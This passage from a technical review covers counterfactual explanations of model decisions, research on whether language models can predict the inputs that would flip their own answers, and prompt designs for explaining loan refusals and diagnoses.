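| No high debt, shorter term | 2 | 0.27 | Approved |
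| Job no longer new, shorter term | 2 | 0.42 | Approved |
| All three | 3 | 0.22 | Approved |

High debt has the largest Shapley value of the three factors, but it is the only one whose removal does not flip the decision, so an applicant who pays it off and reapplies is refused again.

Counting changed facts is a reasonable distance when every feature is a yes or a no. Other data need a common scale, because a change of 1 means little for an income in pounds and a lot for a number of children. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread:

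$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median value. Sums of absolute differences like this one tend to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to explain. The scaling needs adjusting for yes-or-no features, because if more than half of the applicants have the same value, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

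### Valid, minimal, realistic and possible to act on

A proposed counterfactual is valid if the explained model gives a different output when run on the changed input. It is minimal if no smaller change would flip the output. In the loan table, removing the debt is not valid, removing all three factors is valid but not minimal, and the two flips that score 0.47 are both minimal.

A flip should also describe an input that could exist. Researchers usually call this plausibility, but "realistic" is clearer because the requirement is about the changed input, not how convincing the explanation is. Wachter and colleagues show how a search can produce unrealistic inputs. Their network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, and they searched for what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. When their distance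 measure ignored the features' different ranges, one student's counterfactual had a previous grade average of -1.6 and another's had 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. After they adjusted for the ranges, these averages became 3.5 and 2.9, with larger changes in the students' exam scores.

Image classifiers show the same problem in an extreme form. Changes to many pixels, each too small for a person to see, can make a classifier give an entirely different label. The altered images are very near counterfactuals, but someone who wants to know why the classifier chose its label learns little from them. Wachter and colleagues suspect that these images lie slightly outside the range of real images.

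Even a realistic flip may be impossible to act on. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white. No student can act on that, though it is strong evidence that the model's prediction depended on race. The loan applicant can ask for a shorter repayment term today but would have to wait for the job to stop being new. The two flips are equally near, so the letter should probably mention the term first. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals because the nearest one may involve a fact they cannot change.

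Counterfactuals can omit factors that affect the output. Neither of the nearest loan flips changes debt, although debt adds 0.20 to the score. Similarly, a flip that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

Counterfactual flips also hold everything else constant, but in practice changing one input may change others. A shorter repayment term raises the monthly payments, and a model that included those payments might refuse the new application. A minimal flip also usually puts the score just past the limit. The applicant's new score of 0.47 is only 0.03 below the limit, so a retrained model could easily refuse the same application. A letter should say that the current model would have approved the changed application, and should not promise future approval.

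### Searching for flips and narrating them

When someone can run the explained model, a search can supply the narrator with flips that are already known to be valid:

1. Propose changed inputs. Software can list all combinations if there are few features or use an optimiser if there are many, and a language model can suggest candidates.
2. Run the explained model on each changed input and record the output.
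3. Keep the inputs that flip the output. Discard any that could not exist or that the person could not bring about, and sort the rest by distance.
4. Put the remaining flips in the narrator's prompt, with the outputs that the model gave.

A prompt for the loan letter could then be:

> The model scored this application 0.72, and the bank refuses any score of 0.50 or above. We ran the same model on three versions of the application, each with one change. The model gave scores of 0.52 without high debt, 0.47 with a job held for over a year, and 0.47 with a shorter repayment term. Tell the applicant which single changes would have led to approval and which would not. Do not suggest any change not listed here or promise future approval.

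The prompt should include the failed change because many readers would otherwise assume that paying off the debt is enough. The ban on unlisted changes is meant to prevent untested advice, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's suggestion of an 18-month loan.

Several research systems use search to find counterfactuals and a language model to describe them. In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations for Graphs Using Large Language Models*, Giorgi, Campagnano and colleagues (2024) took valid counterfactuals from existing search software for models that classify graphs, which are networks of connected points. They then used open-source language models to put the counterfactuals into words, and they report that the resulting texts were accurate. Verbal descriptions are useful for graphs because a list of added and deleted connections means little to most people.

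Several flips are harder to explain than one, because a reader who gets ten changed applications as rows of data has to work out what they have in common. In *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users*, Fredes (2024) leads the language model through smaller tasks modelled on how a person would reason from such a set, ending with advice on which actions would change the outcome. Fredes calls the results promising but notes that the method still needs tests on other data sets and with people.

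Narratives of the same counterfactual can also differ from one attempt to the next. In *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a language model therefore combines several draft narratives into one, using a prompt that includes a warning that the drafts may overlap or partly contradict each other. Combining drafts can remove an error that appears in only one of them, but not an error that appears in all of them, so software should still compare the changes named in the final text with the changes that the search found.

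### A language model that questions a simulator

Listing every possible change works for a loan form but not for traffic, where several drivers react to each other over time. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses which changes to try. The system, AXIS, answers questions such as why a self-driving car changed lanes.

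AXIS first turns the recorded positions and manoeuvres of the vehicles into text and gives it to the language model with the user's question. The model then sends a command to a traffic simulator. The command can add a vehicle, remove one, make one carry out a specific manoeuvre from a given moment, or ask what one was doing at a given time. The simulator plays the changed scene forward and returns the result as text, including scores for how well the car in question did. The model writes a provisional explanation and sends another command, unless it already has enough information. After at most ten rounds, it writes the final answer.

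In one scenario, a car moves to the left lane after another vehicle cuts in front of it. The language model first simulated the car staying in its lane, which was less safe and less efficient. It then removed the other vehicle, and the car no longer changed lanes. This counterfactual flip let AXIS identify the vehicle that cut in as the cause. When GPT-4.1 explained the same scene without a simulator, it wrongly attributed the lane change to the other vehicle moving ahead and creating space.

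The researchers tested AXIS in ten driving scenarios with five language models. On a scale from 1 to 5, its explanations scored between 0.23 and 0.64 points higher for correctness than those the same models wrote without the simulator. With four of the five models, readers of AXIS explanations were also better at predicting where the car was heading. They were better at predicting its next action with two models and worse with three.

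These gains are less certain than they look. Another language model, Claude 3.5, stood in for the readers and judged correctness, and the standard errors of the correctness scores were about as large as many of the gains. For each AXIS explanation, the researchers also reported the round with the best preference and correctness scores, which favours AXIS over a system that gets only one attempt.

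In two scenarios where another driver behaved irrationally, the language models never tried a change that made a driver break the rules, seemingly on the assumption that everyone drives sensibly. They also did badly when a hidden vehicle was the cause, even though the prompt mentioned that vehicles might be hidden. Each tested result is as reliable as the simulator, but the language model can still fail to test the change that matters. A loan narrator that can submit changed applications to the bank's model would have the same weakness, so when there are only a few features, it is safer to have software try changes to all of them.

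### Asking models for their own flips

A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis usually has no software to search for input changes that would flip the answer, and can only ask the chatbot what would have changed its diagnosis. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate such replies are.

Checking whether a flip is minimal is usually very hard because there are too many possible inputs to try. The researchers avoided this by making small data sets containing every possible input. One had 1,920 combinations of age and education, from which models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. With the others, models predicted whether a patient had heart disease and whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet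 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, first answered for every input. The researchers therefore knew where each model's answers changed and could find the true nearest flip for any input.

They then showed each model its answer and asked it to revise the data so that it would have given the opposite one. In a second version of the prompt, they asked for the smallest revision that would work, one that would fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". This prompt also explained how they would measure the size of a change:

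$$d(x, x') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{range}_k}$$

Here p is the number of features, and the range is the gap between a feature's lowest and highest values. The houses had one to five bedrooms, so adding one bedroom changes that feature by a quarter of its range. Dividing by the four features gives a distance of 0.0625. The overshoot of a valid flip is its distance from the original input minus the nearest true flip's distance from that input.

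Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Data | Request | Valid flips | Exactly the nearest flip | Overshoot of valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any flip | 97.1% | 8.5% | 0.13 |
| Income | Smallest flip | 36.3% | 18.1% | 0.02 |
| House prices | Any flip | 95.6% | under 0.1% | 0.36 |
| House prices | Smallest flip | 19.6% | 12.4% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | Any flip | 97.9% | under 0.1% | 0.36 |
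| Heart disease | Smallest flip | 27.1% | 14.4% | 0.02 |

When the models could make any change, they nearly always flipped their answer but changed far too much. Asked how a house could cost more than $1.5 million, o3 replied in 46% of cases with the largest house in the data, which had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. o3 would have called that house expensive, but the example gives almost no information about where its limit lies. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to flip their answer. Over all three data sets, they found the exact nearest flip in 2.89% of cases when any change was allowed and in 14.9% when asked for the smallest.

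The overshoots for the second request are small partly because they are measured only on valid flips, and a cautious change is most likely to be valid when the original input was already close to the limit.

The two kinds of error would mislead a patient in different ways. Suppose a model predicts heart disease and states that it would have predicted no heart disease at a blood pressure of 110. If a reading of 130 would also have changed the prediction, the patient has a harder target than necessary. If the model gives 130 but would still predict heart disease at that level, the patient may reach the target and get the same prediction.

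Rewording the prompts didn't solve the problem. The researchers had o3 write twenty versions of each prompt and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B with the house data, but none produced flips that were both valid and minimal. This is good evidence that exact phrasing matters little for that model, but the test didn't cover the other six. The pattern was the same with other distance measures and a higher sampling temperature.

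Tests by Mayne and colleagues suggest that few of the flips failed because the models' answers were too unstable to have a clear limit. When the income question was reworded in 50 ways, 91.4% of Llama's failed flips failed under every wording. The researchers also tested whether the models could work out distances. The three reasoning models picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time, but they did not give reliable flips either.

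The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own answers. In 30 written reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict them. The model compared distances correctly but often referred to the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. They then gave it a six-step plan that included considering at least five candidates and imagining each in a new conversation. The share of valid flips rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the overshoot grew slightly. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting how it would answer in another conversation.

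These results are compatible with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which found that self-explanations helped observers predict a model's answers to similar questions. A model can correctly state that blood pressure affects its prediction even if it cannot state the value at which the prediction changes.

### Larger models and closer edits

More recent work is more encouraging about capable models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and how one sentence related logically to another. Each model classified a text, made the smallest edit it could to change its own classification, and then classified the edited text.

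Larger models flipped their own answers more often. Each doubling in size was associated with a success rate 12 percentage points higher, after controlling for task, model family and prompt. On that estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters would have a success rate about 38 points higher than one with 8 billion.

They also compared three ways of asking for the edit. In the basic version, the model received the text and the target classification. In the second, it made the edit in the same conversation as its original classification, which gave the most successful flips in 12 of 20 comparisons. In the third, it first identified the words that had led to its classification, then changed them.

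Asking for this rationale first made the edits smaller and more similar to what people would have changed, but the edits flipped the answer less often. The similarity score was the share of a model's edits that fell inside passages people had marked as evidence for the right classification. If people marked only "dull plot" in a review, and a model changed "dull" to "gripping" and "film" to "movie", one of its two edits would count. Under the rationale-first prompt, the models edited words that a person would consider important, even when those words had not determined the models' own classification. This made the edits more plausible but less faithful, so even when edits closely match human judgement, the model must be run again to check whether they flip its answer.

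Kalyvas and colleagues found that the edits generally stayed close to the original text and that model size mattered a lot. In the tabular tests, the valid flips were usually far from minimal unless the prompt asked for the smallest change, and general ability made no clear difference. Several differences between the studies probably explain these contrasting results.

The studies measured closeness differently. Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edited text with the original, and they state that they did not establish whether a smaller edit would have worked. A model that changes 15 words in a 300-word review leaves about 95% of it intact, but changing one word might have been enough. Only Mayne and colleagues knew the nearest flip, so only they could measure how much of a change was unnecessary.

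The tasks also require different knowledge. A model can turn a negative review into a positive one by replacing "terrible" with "great", which moves the review well past the point where the model's answer changes. To find the smallest edit that flips its answer in the house data, the model has to predict correctly whether that answer changes at 4,000 or 4,500 square feet.

Kalyvas and colleagues compared small and large models within the same families. But all the open models in the tabular tests had at least 27 billion parameters, so those tests could not show an improvement from very small models to medium-sized ones.

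In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven models on six data sets. Their results on model size are less clear. They write that smaller models did better, but the larger model was ahead in 12 of the 18 pairs in their main table.

Larger models are therefore probably better at finding some change that flips their answer, at least in text, but not necessarily the smallest one. All these figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and 2026 models may do better. Anyone can check a new model by repeating the house test, which needs 1,600 answers to map the model's limit and 1,600 more for its proposed flips.

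### Running a proposed flip again

A model's claim that a change to the input would flip its answer is unusually easy to test. If a chatbot diagnoses pneumonia and says it would have diagnosed bronchitis without the fever, someone can remove the fever from the case description and ask again. Until someone has run that test, the explanation should not present the flip as a fact.

The second request has to go into a new conversation. The old one contains the chatbot's first diagnosis, the question about what would change it, and the chatbot's answer that removing the fever would, so its next diagnosis may simply agree with that answer. The flip is also supposed to describe what the chatbot would have answered if the doctor had submitted the changed case from the start, which only a new conversation reproduces. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran their tests both with and without the earlier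 answer in the conversation, and Mayne and colleagues cite that work for the warning that an earlier prediction can bias the check.

This rule applies only to the check. Kalyvas and colleagues got their best results when the model proposed its edit in the original conversation, so it makes sense to ask for the flip there and then test it elsewhere.

A request for the flip should produce something that software can submit directly:

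> Rewrite the case description so that you would no longer diagnose pneumonia. Keep every fact that does not need to change. Return only the complete rewritten description, with no comment and no diagnosis.

A full description is better than a phrase such as "if the fever were milder", which someone else would have to interpret before running the test. The instruction to leave out the diagnosis also matters, because including the new diagnosis would give away the expected answer.

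The tabular results also suggest that it is better to ask for any valid flip and have software reduce it than to ask for the smallest one. Suppose a language model had made the loan decision and proposed removing all three risk factors. Software can restore the original facts one at a time and run the model after each step:

| Step | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors removed | 0.22 | Approved |
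| High debt restored | 0.42 | Approved, so the debt can stay |
| New job also restored | 0.47 | Approved, so the job can stay |
| Long repayment term also restored | 0.72 | Refused, so the term has to change |

The initial proposal was valid but changed more than necessary, and three further runs reduced it to a single change. For a number such as blood pressure, the software can move the value part of the way back towards the original and repeat. This procedure doesn't depend on the model's ability to predict its own answers, but it doesn't guarantee the nearest flip. If the software had restored the repayment term before the job, the job would have been the single change instead. In a larger model, a different starting proposal might lead to a smaller change.

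If a flip fails the test, changing the fact the model named was not enough on its own to change the answer, just as removing the debt was not enough to change the loan decision. If nobody can run the test, the explanation can at most present the change as the model's untested suggestion.

### Flips when the output is sampled

A chatbot that samples its answers may diagnose pneumonia in 14 of 20 runs of the same case and something else in the other six. If a flip only means that one output replaced another, as it has so far, someone who tests a proposed flip with a single new run would appear to confirm an irrelevant edit about 30% of the time.

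Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues for a simple way to define a counterfactual in this situation. To find out what the model might have answered to a changed prompt, run it on that prompt, several times if necessary:

$$P^*(Y^* = y^* \mid Y = y,\, X = x,\, X^* = x^*) = P(Y = y^* \mid X = x^*)$$

The left side is the probability that the model would have given output y* to the changed prompt x*, given that it actually gave y to x. The right side is the probability of y* when someone uses x* as an ordinary prompt, regardless of the original answer. A changed input then explains an output if it resembles the original input but makes a substantially different output likely.

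In the pneumonia case, if the chatbot diagnoses pneumonia in 14 of 20 runs with the fever and 6 of 20 without it, an accurate explanation would report both counts. Saying that the chatbot "would have diagnosed bronchitis" without the fever would overstate the result. With only 20 runs in each set, a drop from 14 to 11 could easily be chance, so detecting small effects takes more runs.

Other researchers give the original answer a larger role. They want to know what would have happened on that particular occasion, with the same luck. In their account, the model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, by adding random noise to its scores:

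$$\text{token} = \arg\max_v\,(s_v + U_v)$$

Here s_v is the model's score for token v, and U_v is the noise for that token. The method uses the model's answer to infer what the noise may have been, then keeps that noise when the prompt is changed.

The two definitions give different probabilities. Suppose the chatbot can only answer "pneumonia" or "bronchitis", and the chance of pneumonia is 70% with the fever and 30% without it. Under the definition that Beckers prefers, the probability that the chatbot would have diagnosed pneumonia without the fever is 30%. The other definition considers only the noise values that led to pneumonia in the original case. A fraction 0.30/0.70 of these would also lead to pneumonia without the fever, so the probability is about 43%.

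Beckers accepts that keeping the noise is useful for some purposes but considers it unsuitable for explanations. Keeping it makes the model more likely to repeat its original answer, while someone looking for a counterfactual explanation wants changes that lead to a different one. It also requires access to the sampling process, which users of the most popular commercial models don't have.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem with keeping the noise for individual tokens. In its example, a model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a changed scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to confront it. Keeping the noise makes the model more likely to pick "2" again, even though its first choice was cautious and this one would be reckless. The paper's method instead carries over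 the meaning of the choice, such as whether it was cautious, and needs only samples from the model.

Anyone who repeats a prompt to test a flip also has to decide which answers count as the same. "Pneumonia" and "a bacterial infection of the lung tissue" are arguably the same diagnosis, but a program that only compares text would record a flip. The doctor or designer should therefore decide before the first run which differences would matter to the patient's treatment, and count only those as flips.

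## Combining the three requests in one prompt

A single prompt can ask for uncertainty, alternative explanations and a counterfactual flip, as long as it supplies the data for each. Suh and colleagues included requests for all three in their 2025 proposal to use a language model to critique technical explanations.

### Seven strategies for a critic

Suh and colleagues compare the critic to an opposing lawyer, whose arguments help a court find the truth. They took the idea partly from an experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate while groups discussed an AI's recommendations, and the groups found it useful. A critic of explanations would see the attribution as well as the recommendation, so it would have more to question.

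Each of their seven strategies consists of an instruction and a sample output. Three of them match the requests in the previous sections:

- Uncertainty awareness: point out uncertainty and the conditions under which the explanation might be unreliable. In the sample output, the model is 78% confident, "but the decision boundary is unstable".
- Alternative explanations: present several interpretations and have users compare them. In the sample, LIME and SHAP name different features as the most important.
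- Counterfactual thinking: show how slight changes to the input would alter the prediction. In the sample, reducing one feature by 10% flips the decision.

The other four tell the critic to look for bias against groups, question users' assumptions, point out the limits of explanation methods, and match the level of detail to the user's expertise. The critic questions users' assumptions when they disagree with a prediction. In the sample output, it asks whether the model might have picked up on something that isn't obvious, which could lead a user to drop a correct objection.

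Suh and colleagues based their list on weaknesses they saw in existing narrators, but they did not test it. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which several language models argue for different viewpoints and a person decides. They outline an evaluation but do not run it. It could measure, for example, how varied the arguments are and whether groups settle on an answer too early.

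The sample outputs contain facts that a narrator can't infer from one attribution table. Finding that a decision boundary is unstable requires retraining the model or probing it with nearby inputs. Comparing LIME with SHAP requires running both, and learning that a 10% reduction flips the decision requires running the model on the reduced value. Suh and colleagues suggest putting examples of good outputs in the prompt. If a designer does this without supplying the data, the narrator can imitate the form of the examples but lacks the facts to complete it accurately.

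### The data behind each request

For the loan letter, the three requests need the following:

| Request | Data in the prompt | How the bank gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The score, the limit and the scores from retrained versions | Retrain the model on several samples of past loans |
| Alternatives | Two attributions, with a definition of each, and a test that separates the possible accounts | Run SHAP, then remove factors one at a time and together |
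| Flips | The model's score for each changed application, including changes that failed | Run the model on the changed applications |

The bottom two rows overlap because running the model with one factor changed shows both whether the decision flips and that factor's removal value. Three runs are therefore enough to test each factor on its own. Retraining takes more compute, but the bank can reuse the retrained versions for every applicant.

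The form of the data also matters, because a narrator can copy "four of five versions would have refused" directly into an explanation for an applicant, but it has to interpret a table of standard errors first.

### A plain and a revised prompt for the loan

A plain explanation prompt might be:

> The bank's model scored this application 0.72, and the bank refuses applications that score 0.50 or above. The Shapley values are 0.20 for high debt, 0.15 for a new job and 0.15 for a long repayment term. Explain the refusal to the applicant clearly and simply.

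It would probably produce something like this:

> We could not approve your application because its risk score was above our limit. Your existing debt was the main reason, and your new job and long repayment term also counted against you. Reducing your debt would improve your chances if you apply again.

The last sentence is technically true, but an applicant who follows the advice and changes nothing else will get another refusal. The revised prompt supplies more data and asks for more:

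> Explain why the bank's model refused this loan application. Use only these data:
>
> - Score: 0.72. The bank refuses scores of 0.50 or above.
> - Scores from five retrained versions of the model: 0.47, 0.63, 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78. Four of the five are high enough for refusal.
> - Shapley values, which divide the gap between a baseline score of 0.22 and this score: high debt 0.20, new job 0.15, long repayment term 0.15.
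> - Fall in score when one factor is removed and the others stay: high debt 0.20, new job 0.25, long repayment term 0.25.
> - Scores for changed applications, from the current model: no high debt, 0.52; job held for over a year, 0.47; shorter repayment term, 0.47; both a longer-held job and a shorter term, 0.42.
>
> Fill in four fields of at most 70 words each.
>
> - Uncertainty: report how far the retrained versions agree. Do not convert this into a percentage.
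> - Alternatives: state where the Shapley values differ from the falls in score. Give up to two explanations of how the factors worked together, and drop any that the changed applications rule out.
> - Changes: state which single changes would have led to approval and which would not.
> - Summary: explain the refusal to the applicant without contradicting the other fields.
>
> If the data are not enough to establish a point, write "not known" and name the missing data. Give only figures that appear in the data.

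A good reply would be:

> Uncertainty: Four of the five retrained versions would also have refused this application, and one would have approved it. Their scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.78.
>
> Alternatives: Shapley values rank high debt first, but removing one factor at a time ranks it last. Changing either the new job or the long term lowered the score to 0.47, and changing both lowered it only to 0.42. Changing both would have lowered it much further if the two factors counted separately, so they count mostly in combination.
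>
> Changes: The model would have approved the application with a job held for over a year, or with a shorter repayment term. It would still have refused the application without the high debt. We don't know whether the retrained versions would approve the changed applications, because the data give only the current model's scores.
>
> Summary: Your score was 0.72, and we refuse scores of 0.50 or above. The combination of a new job and a long repayment term raised your score, and so did your debt. Our current model would have approved the same application with a shorter term, but not if you had only paid off the debt. One of five retrained versions would have approved it unchanged.

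Both replies are illustrations, and a real narrator may do worse. The "not known" tells the bank which runs to do next.

In the law school narratives, Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclaimers used up space meant for other topics. Separate fields prevent this and make an omission easy to spot, since an empty field is more obvious than a missing sentence. Software can easily enforce the ban on other figures by searching the reply for numbers that don't occur in the data, but it won't catch a correct number attached to the wrong claim. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) recommends explicit validation for any text written directly from attribution values, and warns that language models may also present an attribution as a cause.

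### A shorter prompt for self-explanations

A doctor who asks a chatbot to explain its own diagnosis has no retrained versions or SHAP table. The doctor or the hospital's software can still submit the case 20 times and count the diagnoses, then ask:

> In 20 separate runs, you diagnosed pneumonia 14 times for the case below. Return three fields.
>
> - Uncertainty: report this count and no other figure.
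> - Alternatives: name up to two findings that may have led to the diagnosis. For each, give a change to the case that would test it. If you cannot, write "not known".
> - Changed case: rewrite the complete case so that you would no longer diagnose pneumonia. Keep every fact that does not need to change, and do not mention a diagnosis.

The software then submits the changed case in 20 new conversations and shows the doctor both counts. Asking the model to predict its own answers more carefully can't replace these runs, because it made almost no difference when Mayne and colleagues tested it on house prices and other tabular data.

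*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same kind of test to explanations of behaviour in real user conversations. For example, one explanation is that the language model Gemma made a coding error because some parameter names misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers rely on the measured results of such experiments and do not assume that a written explanation is true because it sounds compelling.

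The prompt above doesn't ask the model to score the importance of each finding numerically. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asks for such scores, along with counterfactuals, from models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. Its basic prompt defines the scores but doesn't specify how the model should arrive at them. A doctor couldn't tell whether such scores came from the model's computation or were guesses.

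### Eight prompting strategies compared

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of prompts for narrators, and comes from the group behind the five experiments on energy forecasts. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama-3-8B explained four predictive models' forecasts of the same French household's electricity use. Three were machine-learning models, whose forecasts the narrators explained with SHAP values, LIME values or no attribution, and the fourth was a classical statistical model. The study used eight prompting strategies and three test weeks, and produced 660 narratives.

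GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded each narrative from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts and helpfulness. In a separate test, they ranked narratives from all eight strategies against each other.

| Strategy | What it adds to the basic prompt | Average score | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Merge seven drafts into one | 4.44 | 2.86 |
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 4.35 | 3.92 |
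| Reflexion | Grade and revise the draft up to six times | 4.35 | 3.41 |
| Role | Play a data scientist and teacher | 4.32 | 4.14 |
| Few-shot | Four worked examples | 4.25 | 5.86 |
| Step by step | "Think step-by-step" | 4.17 | 3.71 |
| Outline | A six-part structure to work through | 4.01 | 6.07 |
| Step by step, with examples | Both additions | 4.01 | 6.02 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting lowers quality. The averages don't support this well, because they left DeepSeek-R1, the best narrator, out of both step-by-step conditions on the grounds that it already reasons this way. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66 overall. If it scored about the same with the basic prompt, the other two narrators must have averaged

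$$\frac{3 \times 4.35 - 4.66}{2} \approx 4.20$$

on that prompt, against 4.17 when told to think step by step. Most of the apparent loss would then come from the missing narrator. The ranking test compares like with like, since only GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B had narratives for all eight strategies. There, the basic prompt did slightly worse than the same prompt with the step-by-step instruction.

The choice of language model mattered more than the prompt's wording. GPT-4o averaged 4.29 and Llama-3-8B 3.90. The best strategy also differed between narrators, so a bank should test the revised prompt on its own narrator.

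These scores don't measure the three disclosures. The study partly covers uncertainty, because the basic prompt asks how much confidence to place in the forecast and the helpfulness criterion gives credit for error rates and uncertainty ranges. But none of the criteria rewards an alternative explanation or a counterfactual, and the accuracy criterion covers only the information that a narrative gives. The grades barely differed between narratives written with and without an attribution. Narratives about the machine-learning models averaged 4.24 without one and 4.28 with SHAP or LIME. In the group's later experiments, narratives of similar quality did not help language-model judges with any of five tasks.

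Narratives about the statistical model scored lowest, averaging 4.10, although the prompt included a full statistical summary with coefficients and standard errors. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that statistical notation is harder to put into plain language than attributions. The predictive models also differed in other ways, but the result fits the advice to give language models simple counts.

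### Critic role or neutral instruction

There is no direct evidence on whether a narrator told to play an "adversary" explains better than one given neutral instructions. Two studies tested friendlier roles. In the energy study, telling the narrator to play an approachable data scientist and teacher raised relevance to lay users from 4.36 to 4.48 but lowered accuracy from 4.70 to 4.58.

*How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Oshchepkov and Tommasel, 2026) isolated the effect of a role more cleanly. Language models explained why a recommender had picked a particular song or film for a user. One prompt gave the model the user's profile and history. Another gave it the same information but told it to write as a music or film critic for a newsletter of personal recommendations. GPT-4.1-mini, which also wrote the explanations in the main comparison, graded the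 explanations from 1 to 5.

The newsletter role raised persuasiveness by 0.30 for songs and 0.27 for films but lowered transparency by 0.07 and 0.12, so it made the text more convincing without making it more informative. Conversely, an adversarial role might make the narrator sound doubtful about everything, including the tested flips. Neutral fields are probably the safer default because they specify what the narrator should question. A designer who wants a critic can run one separately on the finished explanation.

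### Examples and the order of fields

In the energy study, worked examples raised the helpfulness score from 4.36 with the basic prompt to 4.53, the highest of any strategy, but lowered accuracy from 4.70 to 4.33. One of the printed examples may partly account for the gain in helpfulness. It explains a sales forecast for a Spanish supermarket chain and ends by calling the forecast plausible within an error range of 16,800 euros. Narrators that imitate it will mention a margin of error, which counts toward the helpfulness score.

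But the example applies a typical error to a single forecast, which is the same mistake GPT-4o made for the November week. A narrator can therefore copy mistakes from examples as well as good practices. If a designer includes examples, at least one should contain a "not known", and none should contain figures that a narrator could mistake for the applicant's.

Nobody seems to have tested the order of the fields. The revised prompt puts the summary last so that the model doesn't commit to a main reason before it writes the other fields. The recommender study offers some indirect support for this order. In one condition, the model analysed the user's preferences in a separate section, which the researchers discarded, before it wrote the explanation. That condition scored highest for transparency and accuracy, though for films its lead over the condition with the same information but no analysis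 was small (3.71 against 3.69 for transparency).

The bank can show the fields in a different order than the model wrote them. An applicant may want the summary first, so software can move it to the top.

### One call or several

Designers can also send the reply back for correction. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* tested several correction loops on 100 narratives about predictions of outcomes such as exam results and strokes. The starting narratives came from the worst of four runs, to leave room for improvement. In the simplest loop, an evaluator gave the narrator only a list of its errors.

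In some versions, a critic turned the list into specific instructions, such as where to move a sentence. The researchers expected this to help. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of unfaithful narratives changed as follows over two revisions:

| Feedback to the narrator | At the start | After one revision | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of errors | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| List of errors and instructions written by software | 30 | 10 | 8 |
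| List of errors and instructions condensed by a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |

The shortest feedback worked best, perhaps because the narrator still had the SHAP table and could look up the right values. Each version ran only once, so the differences may be partly due to chance. The counts also come from the same evaluator that gave the feedback, and this evaluator sometimes reported errors in correct narratives. The loop checks only agreement with the SHAP table, so a narrative with no uncertainty, alternative explanations or counterfactuals can pass as fully faithful.

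Adding a reviewer for coherence lowered the accuracy of the feature ranks on four of the five data sets. In one case, the reviewer's feedback to the narrator was to delete "slightly" because the text had called the same feature the most influential. A reviewer like this could also hide a real disagreement in the loan explanation, where one method ranks debt first and another ranks it last.

Merging drafts carries a similar risk. In the last step of self-consistency, the model resolves contradictions between the drafts, as prompted. If three of seven drafts give a different main reason from the other four, that disagreement is evidence of uncertainty, and software should count it before the model merges the drafts. Self-consistency had the best score in the energy study, but it used about seven times as many tokens as the basic prompt for a gain of 0.09 points.

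A reasonable starting point for the loan letter is to make one call for the explanation and a second only if software finds an error. Each repeated run used to measure uncertainty in a self-explanation still needs its own call.

### A warning outside the prose

The narrator can omit the uncertainty field from its summary, even when the field is accurate. The bank can avoid this by having software print a fixed line above the letter: "One of five retrained versions of our model would have approved this application." Lukassen and colleagues recommend a separate warning of this kind for unusual inputs.

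The recommender study shows how well fluent text can hide a weak basis for a recommendation. One of its three recommenders used no information about the user and suggested whatever was most popular. For these suggestions, explanations from fixed templates, which mentioned the item's broad appeal, scored an average of 1.93 for songs and 2.34 for films. Language models with access to the user's history linked the same items to the user's tastes, and their explanations scored between 4.03 and 4.18, close to their scores for the personalised recommenders.

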